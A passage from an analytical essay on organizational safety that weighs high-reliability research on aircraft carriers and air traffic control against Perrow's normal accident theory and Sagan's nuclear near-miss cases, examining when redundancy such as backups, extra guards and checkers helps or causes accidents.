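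This gives every sailor on deck a veto. Heimann's theory predicts that so many vetoes should cause many needless stops. Suppose a hundred people could each halt a landing, and each did so wrongly once in 10,000 landings. About one landing in a hundred would then be stopped needlessly, or roughly two a day when flying is heavy. A carrier can tolerate this because a pilot who can't land usually circles and tries again a few minutes later. A space shuttle that missed its launch might wait for days or weeks, under national attention. The short delay from a false alarm probably does as much as naval culture to keep sailors free to use their veto.

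The veto also gives sailors a reason to keep watching. If a sailor who noticed a loose cable had to persuade three superiors before anyone acted, the response would often come too late, and after a few such experiences the sailor might stop looking.

### A ship that is also a school

Nearly the whole crew of a carrier changes about every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. New people arrive even during a deployment. By the usual standards of management, this is a terrible way to run a dangerous operation, and Rochlin and colleagues admit that it has drawbacks. An officer who is especially good at a task may never do it at sea again, and the crew may lose a good idea when the person who had it leaves.

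The researchers nevertheless credit turnover with much of the Navy's success. Because new people keep arriving, all but the most junior are both learning and teaching. A lieutenant commander, for example, does his own job, trains his juniors and studies for his next post. New officers question old habits, and the chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move between similar ships, defend them. The researchers thought this constant argument protected the crew from complacency, which they associated with stable and unchallenging work. Moving people around also gives them experience of several jobs, which makes them useful as reserves.

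Judging by the other organizations in the study, turnover itself is probably not necessary. Air traffic controllers in the 1980s seldom left, apart from those who lost their jobs in the 1981 strike, and managers in both air traffic control and the power grid emphasized stable teams and long experience. Yet the researchers counted these organizations as highly reliable too. All of them trained their people intensively. It seems more likely that training makes them reliable, and that turnover helps mainly by forcing the Navy to keep training.

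One episode suggests how much the training matters. Before a deployment, a carrier's crew spends months on a "workup", first handling single aircraft and then more and more at a time. On one ship that the researchers followed, the Navy cut the workup by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. They got through it, partly because the referees adjusted their grading of the ship, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The officers and sailors were openly unhappy with their performance.

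The same people were aboard to listen, take over and call a halt, but they did it less well after losing two weeks of practice. The evidence comes from only one ship, and the researchers judged the risk by eye, but it is some of the best in the study because it concerns a change. In a note, they suggest that the then-recent grounding of Enterprise on a rock off San Diego may have had a related cause. Enterprise was taking part in an exercise that combined the elements of what were usually two separate exercises.

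### Extra eyes in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can use distance as slack, which a carrier doesn't have room to do. They keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, far more than the aircraft need to miss each other. Even so, two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each would close that gap in 20 seconds. A colleague who arrived after the mistake would hardly have time to understand the screen, so a backup has to be watching already.

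"Working in Practice But Not in Theory" (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes how air traffic controllers use extra people. In quiet periods, controllers work by the rules and their supervisors supervise. When traffic builds up, free colleagues gather behind the busiest controllers, watch the same screen, and point out conflicts developing between aircraft. Supervisors join in as helpers, and rank matters less than knowing the traffic. The controller at the screen still makes the decisions and instructs the pilots. When the rush is over, everyone returns to the routine. Controllers have a third way of working for emergencies, with roles assigned and rehearsed beforehand.

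The extra people are therefore present only when they are likely to be needed. This is cheaper than seating two controllers at every screen all day, and probably better for their attention, because someone who comes over to help a colleague in difficulty has a reason to look hard. But it works only if someone on the shift is free to come over. If managers staff a center for average traffic, everyone will be busy during the peaks, when help is needed.

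Managers can also use up this slack by merging jobs. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, work the tower often split between two people. The helicopter route also passed just below the path of landing aircraft, so thin staffing was at most one cause among several. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of air traffic control, reports a gap between HRO theory and practice.

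### From extra people to habits of attention

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn the group's findings into advice for organizations in general. In *Managing the Unexpected*, they tell business managers that dealing with small daily problems is probably one of their best investments, because neglected problems can grow into crises.

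Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits of high-reliability organizations. People in these organizations are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of something worse. They are reluctant to simplify, and distrust the first neat explanation. They are sensitive to operations, meaning they pay attention to what is currently happening on the deck or the screen. They are committed to resilience, so they prepare to contain errors they failed to prevent. They defer to expertise, letting whoever knows most make the decision in a crisis, regardless of rank.

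Redundancy isn't on the list, although several of the habits are hard to practise without it. A crew can't hand a decision to the person who knows most if only one person knows anything about it. But the emphasis has moved from how many people are watching to how well they watch. This partly answers Ting, since a dozen listeners who all expect trouble may not rely on each other to listen. It also makes safety depend on people staying worried. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the five habits, calls them lessons in a continuing "struggle for alertness" and admits that chronic worry is not easy to sustain.

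The habits are also easier to recognize after an accident than before one, because almost any disaster turns out to have had small warnings that somebody ignored. To test whether the habits predict safety, researchers would have to rate organizations on them first and then wait to see which had accidents.

### What a study of successes can show

The researchers chose organizations because they had succeeded. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still "selects on the dependent variable", which means picking cases by the outcome one hopes to explain. If a hundred organizations each had a 5 percent chance of a disaster every year, about 36 of them would have none in twenty years, purely by luck. Anyone who studied only those 36 would find things they had in common, such as training and checklists, but might never learn that the other 64 had them too.

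An error rate of one in a million arresting gear settings is too low to be explained by luck. Luck could explain the absence of much rarer events, such as a serious accident at a particular nuclear plant. Even where success is clearly real, studying only successes can't show which practice produced it. The carriers combined listeners, reserves, stop authority, constant training and strict discipline, and there was no similar carrier without listeners to compare them with.

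Some of what the researchers saw may have served no purpose. Roberts retells an old army story about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the position was left over from when someone had to hold the horses. She thinks that HROs probably have such leftovers too, and that her group would have missed them because it knew little of the organizations' history. She also points out that the group studied only parts of organizations. Flight operations are only one of the activities aboard a carrier, and the researchers could not say how reliable flight operations affected the safety of the Navy as a whole.

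Another difficulty is that these organizations were well funded and did work that the public would not allow to fail. Few hospitals or chemical plants can train their staff continuously. When the Navy cut training by two weeks to save money, the effects were visible within months. A poorer organization that copied these practices might benefit much less from them.

Perrow also accused the researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. The researchers did admire their subjects, and the 1987 article thanks the Navy as a "gracious host". But they also learned about the shortened workup and the lenient referees through close observation, and a public report might well have left out both.

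The Berkeley group had replies to much of this. Bourrier explains that they never meant to draw a representative sample or to test whether a given organization was an HRO. They wanted to know how organizations that would be expected to fail manage not to, so they had to study some that had not failed. Earlier scholars had mostly studied accidents, which is also selection by outcome, and accidents are easier to explain once they have happened. The group did not set out to give advice either. Rochlin wrote that making things work better was not why they were there. In a 1994 exchange with Perrow and Sagan, La Porte denied that his work competed with Perrow's and thought it could be read as a continuation.

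This is a good defense of the fieldwork, but it doesn't support the stronger claim others have often drawn from it, that adopting the same practices will make an organization safe. Both Roberts and Bourrier complain that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

Rochlin and colleagues made one testable forecast, about the Soviet Union, which was then building large carriers. Its navy had a more rigid hierarchy and far less on-the-job training, so they expected it to need several workups of two or three years each before it approached Western rates of flying, and to lose lives while learning. Russia's only large carrier never came close to those rates, and it lost two fighters off Syria in 2016 after trouble with its arresting gear. But the navy lost its funding when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so this record is weak evidence about the effects of hierarchy or training.

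A better comparison is the US Navy's loss of a jet in May 2025, which went into the Red Sea when an arresting wire failed on the carrier Harry S. Truman. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor maintenance, low manning, limited knowledge and insufficient training among the causes. The Associated Press reports that the equipment lacked a part meant to hold a large pin in place, and that the pin gradually slid out over at least 50 landings before it broke. People listening for a wrong setting could not have heard the pin move. The crew had been flying almost every day under missile attack, and the maintenance workers struggled to find time to service the equipment.

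Investigators also described a decline in habits. They found that the arresting-gear sailors lacked motivation and thought that easy access to Wi-Fi might have contributed, according to *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025). Sailors spoke of a culture of "just get it done". Rochlin and colleagues had noticed a mild form of this in 1987, when they wrote that the Navy was reluctant to admit, until very late, that it was not ready.

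The Truman had too few people, too little training, worn-out routines and a war, so we can't tell from its case which of these mattered most. But the case does show that American carriers don't always maintain the practices of 1987. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, escorting the Truman, mistook the carrier's own jets for enemy missiles and shot one down. The crew had colleagues around them who could have objected. Investigators blamed poor training, too much reliance on technology and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a shipmate is about to make a mistake.

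## Why did Perrow and Sagan conclude that backups can cause accidents?

The extra people aboard the Gettysburg failed to stop a mistake, but they did not cause it. Charles Perrow argued that backups can also cause accidents. One of his examples in *Normal Accidents* was the Fermi reactor in Michigan, whose designers worried that its fuel might melt and collect at the bottom of the vessel. They put a metal cone there to spread the molten fuel out, and late in the project they lined it with zirconium sheets as an added precaution. In October 1966, a piece of the zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again in 1970.

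The zirconium had no part in cooling the reactor and could interfere with the coolant only because both were in the same vessel. The engineers were thinking about molten fuel and did not consider that the metal might come loose.

### Why trying harder is not enough

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow contrasts an assembly line, which has very little interactive complexity, with a chemical plant, which has a lot. A breakdown halfway along the line does not interact in any surprising way with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other, and operators who see only gauges may not realize that the two are connected.

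Coupling is separate from complexity. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because engineers may understand why it is breaking and still have no time to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can replace an absent one, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

Either property alone is manageable. When a system is complex but slow, people have time to work out what is going wrong and improvise. They can't improvise in a fast but simple system, but its designers can foresee the likely failures and provide the right backups. If a system is both complex and fast, operators have no time to improvise, and designers can't prepare backups for interactions they did not foresee. Perrow concluded that such a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard everyone tries to prevent one. He called these accidents "normal" because they are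 inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

A simple count, which is not Perrow's, shows how backups can make this worse. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and 161,700 groups of three. If engineers give every part a backup, the system has 200 parts, 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Doubling the parts multiplies the pairs by about four and the groups of three by about eight. Nearly all these combinations are harmless, and good designers keep most parts from touching each other. But nobody can test them all, so a dangerous combination, such as a loose sheet of metal and a coolant inlet, may go unnoticed.

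### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A fault stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The backup pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup lines closed. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room wrongly indicated that the valve had shut, because it registered only that the valve had received the signal to shut.

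Emergency pumps then began forcing more water into the reactor. The operators thought from their instrument readings that it already had too much. They cut the flow back, as they had been trained to do, and more than half the core melted.

Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was a failure of the light, a safety device the plant had recently installed. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone. The official investigators put much of the blame on the operators, but Perrow disagreed. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the dispute, quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

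Two of the failures were in safety arrangements, but they did different kinds of harm. The backup water supply's valves were closed, so the plant was about as badly off as it would have been without a backup. The light made the plant worse off than it would have been with no light, because operators would then have had a reason to check the valve.

After about two hours, someone who had just arrived in the control room realized what was wrong, and Perrow thinks the whole core might otherwise have melted. Unlike the people already there, the newcomer had not spent the morning acting on a mistaken explanation. This was the kind of personnel redundancy that La Porte's group admired on aircraft carriers, and it probably prevented a catastrophe in the accident that made Perrow a pessimist.

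### Who watches the backup?

A backup also needs a person or system to decide when to use it. Downer explains that when an airliner's engine fails, an electronic system has to detect the failure, cut the fuel, move the rudder and make up the missing thrust. That system can fail too. If engineers give it a backup, something else has to decide between the two, so at some point they have to rely on a part with no backup.

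The decision can go wrong even if the plane could fly home on either engine. In January 1989 an engine failed on a British Midland 737 over England. The pilots shut down the working one, and the plane crashed near Kegworth, short of the runway. Cockpit gauges showed which engine was vibrating, but pilots had come to regard such gauges as unreliable.

Backups can also hide faults. The rudder control on the 737 had two slides, one that handled most rudder movements and one that served as a backup. American regulators complained in 1995 that the backup slide could fail without anyone noticing. One more failure would then be enough to cause a disaster, while everyone believed it would take two.

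Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a backup that was dangerous because it worked as designed. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

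### Perrow's chart

Perrow placed industries and organizations on a chart according to how complex and how tightly coupled he thought they were.

| | Low interactive complexity | High interactive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, DNA research |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

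Perrow expected normal accidents mainly among the organizations in the top right of his chart. Research and development firms are below them, next to universities. They meet surprises constantly, but they can usually leave a puzzling experiment for a few days. However, Perrow put work on DNA in the top right, so he did not think all research was safe. A laboratory where each step set off the next before anyone had looked at the result would also belong higher on the chart than an ordinary one.

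Perrow wanted governments to simplify and slow down, scale back, or abandon the systems in the top right that could kill hundreds of people at once. He doubted that better management could make them safe, because they need two opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds at once and in the same way, but complexity requires giving authority to the people closest to the trouble, who may be the only ones able to make sense of it. The Berkeley researchers thought the organizations they studied managed both by switching between them, as air traffic controllers do when a rush begins. Perrow thought this was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

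In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues object that the chart fits the accident record badly. They point out that airliners have very few accidents despite being in the top right, while mining, which is lower on the chart, has historically been very dangerous. Their objection is not entirely fair, because Perrow was predicting only accidents in which several failures interact. He blamed most mining deaths on single-component failures, which better maintenance or training could have prevented.

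But that defense means the theory covers much less than its reputation suggests. Perrow says that the famous disasters of the years after his book, Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez, were not normal accidents either, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Hopkins concludes in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too vague to determine which ones.

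Perrow also admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have been reasoning in a circle. If air traffic control had few accidents, he might have inferred that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. He suggested that someone test the scheme with more rigorous measures on systems he had not examined. Wolf and Berniker later did something like this for the petroleum industry, and Perrow reports that their results supported him.

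### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan thought the two schools disagreed enough for historical evidence to show which was right. In *The Limits of Safety* he compared their claims in a table, which Borrie reproduces in *A Limit to Safety*. According to high reliability theory, redundancy improves safety because duplication and overlap can make "a reliable system out of unreliable parts", while according to normal accident theory, it often causes accidents because it makes systems more complex and opaque and encourages people to take risks. The schools also disagree about whether organizations really put safety first and whether they learn from their accidents.

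Sagan tested these claims on the American nuclear arsenal, a case that should have favored the optimists. No American nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, national leaders cared a great deal about preventing such an accident, and the people who handled the weapons were under military discipline. Sagan makes the same argument in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where he calls the United States a tough test of his pessimism. If its professional, civilian-controlled military had serious problems, other countries' forces would probably have worse ones.

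The test was somewhat less tough than this suggests. Perrow's chart had already put military early warning among the systems most prone to accidents, so his theory predicted trouble there. The case was a hard test only for the part of Sagan's argument about discipline and leadership.

The military also had an extraordinarily difficult job. It had to be able to launch at a moment's notice under any circumstances while ensuring that no weapon ever went off by accident or without authority. Sagan did not think the commands were incompetent. In a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that they did this "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should have expected.

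### A test tape and a satellite

On the morning of October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, called NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. They reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They rechecked the data, which still showed an attack. NORAD waited for the explosion, but none came.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, someone checking the software and displays had loaded a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. At the same moment, a real satellite rose over the horizon and showed up on the radar. The operators would have had only a drill with the tape alone, or an unexplained object with the satellite alone, but the two together looked like a missile.

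The radar was itself an extra safeguard. It normally tracked satellites, and the Air Force had hurriedly turned it toward Cuba because the existing warning radars faced the wrong way. Sagan found that two other safeguards were missing that morning. Radars with overlapping coverage, whose data could have contradicted Moorestown's report, were not working, and the unit that normally warned operators about passing satellites had other duties during the crisis.

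The operators' recheck did not help because it used the same data as the first look. The alarm ended only when independent evidence showed that Florida had not been hit. In a real attack, that evidence would have come too late.

### The bomber over Thule

The United States had a missile-warning radar at Thule, in northern Greenland. If it went silent, commanders needed to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had broken. In November 1961 they lost contact with all their warning radars at once. The supposedly independent communication lines all ran through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, according to a Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list of nuclear mishaps drawn largely from Sagan's book. Bomber crews across the country prepared to take off. A B-52 already flying near Thule then radioed the base and reported that nobody had attacked it.

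The bomber was a useful backup to the radar. The Air Force kept one circling over Thule for years and also had sensors that would send an alarm if a nuclear weapon exploded nearby. If the radar went silent, commanders could check both the bomber and the sensors.

On January 21, 1968, the bomber on this duty caught fire. According to PS Audio's *command and control*, seat cushions had blocked a vent carrying very hot air from the engines. The crew bailed out, and the plane hit the ice seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

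Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if the bomber crash near Thule had set off a nuclear explosion. The link to the radar would probably have gone dead, the bomber would have stopped answering its radio, and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion. Each signal was meant to check the others, but all of them would have indicated a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the flight map the president had approved showed no bomber near Thule, so officials in Washington might not have thought of a crash.

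The danger was hypothetical. After a crash, a bomb would still have had to detonate, and commanders would have had to retaliate without waiting for signs of an attack anywhere else. The bomber had helped in 1961, and on the actual record it did more good than harm. Still, the Air Force could have had most of the benefit without the bombs, since an unarmed plane could watch a radar station equally well. It used an armed one because the bombers were already in the air, ready for war. One crew did two jobs, which is the kind of overlap Landau praised, but this brought the hazards of one job to the place where the crew did the other. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that the day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

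Leveson reads the nuclear record more favorably. She credits the absence of accidental detonations to conservative engineering, which isolated the parts that set off a bomb and relied on simple mechanical devices. Such engineering probably explains much of the record, but the bombs of the 1960s were much less protected in this way than later ones. Borrie recounts that when a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single low-voltage switch kept one of its bombs from exploding.

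### Why organizations did not learn

If organizations learned from every near-accident, complex systems might slowly become safe. In his book, Sagan gave several reasons why organizations often don't learn from them, and Perrow thought these reasons were the book's main addition to his own theory.

One reason is that groups within an organization have different priorities. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety design of nuclear weapons, proposed better safety devices for existing warheads. According to Borrie, the Air Force resisted because it wanted to spend its money on new weapons. The engineers had correctly identified the problem but did not control the budget.

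Secrecy makes learning harder because people can't study accidents they have never heard of. The United States had thousands of incidents involving nuclear weapons during the Cold War, most of them minor, and the full list came out only much later under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy keeps information from critics as well as spies, and an officer who would be embarrassed by an accident can often decide who learns of it.

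Blame has a similar effect. If investigators decide that an operator caused an accident, the organization can retrain or dismiss the operator and leave the design unchanged. Other staff then learn to report less. Perrow adds that investigators look for faults only at places that have had accidents. American inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas in 1985. After the leak, they returned and called it an accident waiting to happen.

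The warning system is a good test of whether the military learned. In 1962 a test tape helped produce a false alarm at Moorestown. In November 1979 an exercise tape on a NORAD computer produced another, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused a third. NORAD did learn from the 1979 alarm and built a separate site for testing, but this was seventeen years after Moorestown. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, as Perrow argued, but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, which was closer to La Porte's view.

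Hopkins thinks that adding interests and power to Perrow's theory replaces it instead of expanding it. This seems right for the Air Force's budget. A service that won't pay for safer warheads will have more accidents even if its systems are simple and slow. Sagan's evidence on this point supports pessimism about organizations but does little to show that complexity and coupling are the cause of accidents.

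### The straw man speaks

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about the book, including a comment by La Porte titled "A Strawman Speaks Up". He complained that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group's observations into a "high reliability theory", in which following the right practices guaranteed safety, and had then refuted that theory. The group had described how some unusually safe organizations worked and had never claimed that the same practices would prevent accidents everywhere.

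La Porte was right that the field reports were more cautious than the position Sagan's table assigns to the optimists, that good design and management can prevent accidents. His complaint is less convincing about redundancy. The 1987 article on carriers attributed much of the ships' safety to redundancy, so Sagan could fairly ask whether backups could also do harm.

In *The limits of safety: the enhancement of a theory of accidents* (reprinted in a 2006 anthology), Perrow welcomed the attention to group interests, which he thought the Berkeley researchers had neglected. He still regarded their work as at least partly a competing theory. In his reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan wanted to explain when leaders and their subordinates would care enough about safety to make sacrifices for it, instead of assuming that they did. In a rejoinder to Perrow, La Porte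 and Rochlin again insisted that they had asked a different question from his.

Both sides could be right about accident rates. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear plants, each with a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident every year. A researcher who follows one plant for fifty years has a 95 percent chance of seeing no serious accident, and may reasonably ask what its staff are doing so well. Over the same period, the country would average one accident every ten years, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. Perrow would call such an accident normal. Organization theory can't settle whether that rate is acceptable, which depends on how many people each accident would kill.

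If the Berkeley group's view of redundancy applies to nuclear plants, adding another backup should usually lower their accident rate, but if Perrow and Sagan are right, the rate may rise. The Fermi and Thule cases show that a backup can create a danger, but not how often this happens compared with how often backups prevent accidents. Sagan looked for cases in which safeguards had misfired, while the Berkeley group looked for organizations where safeguards seemed to work.

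### Could an accident prove either side wrong?

Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or whether the long decline in crashes proves his opponents right. They add that Sagan's near-accidents could be evidence of either great luck or strong defenses.

A safe record cannot refute the claim that a system will *eventually* have an accident, because the accident could still happen later. A claim about how often accidents happen is easier to test, but evidence about rare disasters accumulates very slowly. There has been no accidental nuclear detonation in about eighty years. If the true risk were nearly 4 percent a year, which most people would not find reassuring, there would still be a 5 percent chance of going that long without one.

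A safety record that counts only catastrophes can also reflect luck. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been equally deadly but were not, because the weather was different or few people lived nearby.

The optimists' view is also hard to refute. If a high-reliability organization has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had already lost the habits that made it reliable, as may have happened on the Truman. Roberts's definition makes the view even harder to refute, because the tens of thousands of avoided failures it requires are easy to accumulate. Dulac and colleagues point out that most dangerous operations could fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization could have a fatal accident every day and still meet the definition. They also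 note that carrier landings, the best-known example of high reliability, have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

Comparisons within one industry are more informative than either kind of record. Researchers could rate refineries for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident histories, and then see which had more accidents. It would count against Perrow's theory if the complex, tightly coupled refineries had no more accidents than the others. To test the effect of backups, researchers would also have to compare similar plants with different numbers of backups, or follow plants before and after they added some.

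### Reliable and unsafe

Leveson and colleagues think both schools mistakenly treated safety as reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system made of reliable parts can still do unacceptable harm, which makes it unsafe. In December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs on the way down, which produced a brief signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, so a second computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too.

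A chemical plant that never operates is safe but unreliable. An aircraft carrier could have fewer accidents if it landed only its best pilots in good weather, but it would be less effective in combat.

Leveson and colleagues also think that the two schools were talking about different systems. The Berkeley group studied air traffic control and peacetime carriers, where aircraft can usually wait or go elsewhere. These systems are loosely coupled by design, despite what the Berkeley group believed, and their extra people mostly caught random slips by individuals. Perrow was concerned with design errors in tightly coupled systems, and a second copy of the same design doesn't help against those. If this is right, the carriers' safety is little evidence against Perrow. It may even support him, since his theory predicts few normal accidents in loosely coupled systems.

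Every sailor on a carrier's deck, for example, has a veto. It works because stopping is nearly always safe there, with an empty sea around the ship. Leveson and colleagues point out that at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot needs to be free to abandon a landing, but she can't see the whole airport, so someone has to arrange the runways and the traffic to make her decision safe.

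Leveson and colleagues mainly criticize Perrow for considering only one way of making systems safer, which is redundancy. He was right that redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that might interfere with each other, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. These methods often make a system simpler, and Leveson and colleagues consider them cheaper and more effective than backups. For example, hospitals used to keep concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, on ordinary wards, where nurses sometimes mistook it for a harmless solution. A second nurse might have caught the mistake, but many hospitals instead moved the concentrate to the pharmacy so that ward nurses could no longer pick it up by accident.

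## At what point does adding guards or checkers make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites. Sagan called this the simplest and most tempting solution. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that extra guards could leave a site less secure, for three reasons. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards who know they have colleagues may watch less carefully. Managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work. Sagan concluded that plants should not assume more guards meant more security, but he did not conclude that they should stop hiring.

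### Four engines can be worse than two

Sagan explained the danger of a traitor among the guards with an analogy to aircraft engines, and Downer gives a version with easy numbers. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its engines, and each engine fails on one flight in ten. Most failed engines simply stop, but one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Each engine therefore explodes on 1 percent of flights and stops quietly on 9 percent. A plane with *n* engines survives if none explodes and at least one keeps running, so

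probability of losing the plane = 1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ)

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop quietly | Plane lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The second engine makes the plane much safer. The third makes it slightly more dangerous, because it adds another 1 percent chance of an explosion and there was little risk left for it to remove. Sagan's own example was more pessimistic, assuming that four in ten engine failures would disable the other engines too. If each engine still failed on one flight in ten, a plane with three engines would be more dangerous than one with a single engine.

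Extra engines are harder to justify when each engine is more reliable. If each failed only once in 100,000 flights, and a tenth of failures were still explosions, two engines would both stop by chance about once in twelve billion flights, but one of them would explode about once in 500,000. A third engine would raise the total risk by half. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

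In July 1989 the third engine of a United Airlines DC-10, mounted in the tail, blew up, and shrapnel cut all three of the hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer. The crew saved some of the passengers by steering with the two wing engines, as Landau's pilot might have done.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that spread from one unit to another from failures with a common external cause, which helps to show when an extra unit does harm. Volcanic ash that stops four engines would also have stopped two, so the extra engines neither help nor harm in that case. But if a failure in one engine can spread to the others, each extra engine adds another place for a failure to start. For hardware in general, Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations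 of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, find that a redundant part usually reduces the chance of failure, though by less than managers expect.

A guard who secretly works for the attackers is like an engine that explodes. If one guard in a thousand would do this, a force of 20 has a 2 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance. Sagan later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* with Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard. It cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. We can't infer from this large share how likely any one guard is to steal, or whether sites with larger guard forces lose more to theft.

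Bunn, one of the critics of Sagan's article when it came out, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a large force can also survive a traitor better. If three attackers face five guards and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards makes little difference to the fight. The traitor might still do great harm by opening a gate, but a large force can spare enough people to keep two together wherever one alone could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under such a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

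### The helicopters over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft. Their pilots picked up two unknown helicopters on radar, could not identify them electronically, and flew past to look. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, each pilot made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings.

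The lead pilot thought the two helicopters were Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-made type, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not identified them, but he didn't tell the lead pilot this, and he shot one down when told to fire. Each pilot was therefore relying on the other, and the lead pilot's identification was wrong.

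Other people could have stopped the fighter pilots. The crew of the radar plane controlling the flights knew that the Black Hawks had gone into the area, but when the pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, nobody on the radar plane told them that these might be American. An officer on the radar plane had the authority to call off the attack. Standing orders required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to that officer, and a commander had repeated the requirement about a week earlier, but the pilots did not do so.

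It is hard to say how much of this was social shirking. The lead pilot made some effort, comparing what he saw with pictures he carried. Nobody knows whether he would have made a second pass if he had been alone. An Air Force official told investigators that more than 130 mistakes had contributed. Leveson and her coauthors point out that almost everyone had told the pilots to expect no friendly helicopters. The pilots had trained on ground-level photographs of Black Hawks without the extra fuel tanks that these helicopters carried. A policy of keeping radio messages short also discouraged them from clearing up a vague answer. The accident is clearer evidence of a simpler problem, mistaking a colleague's vague answer for an independent check.

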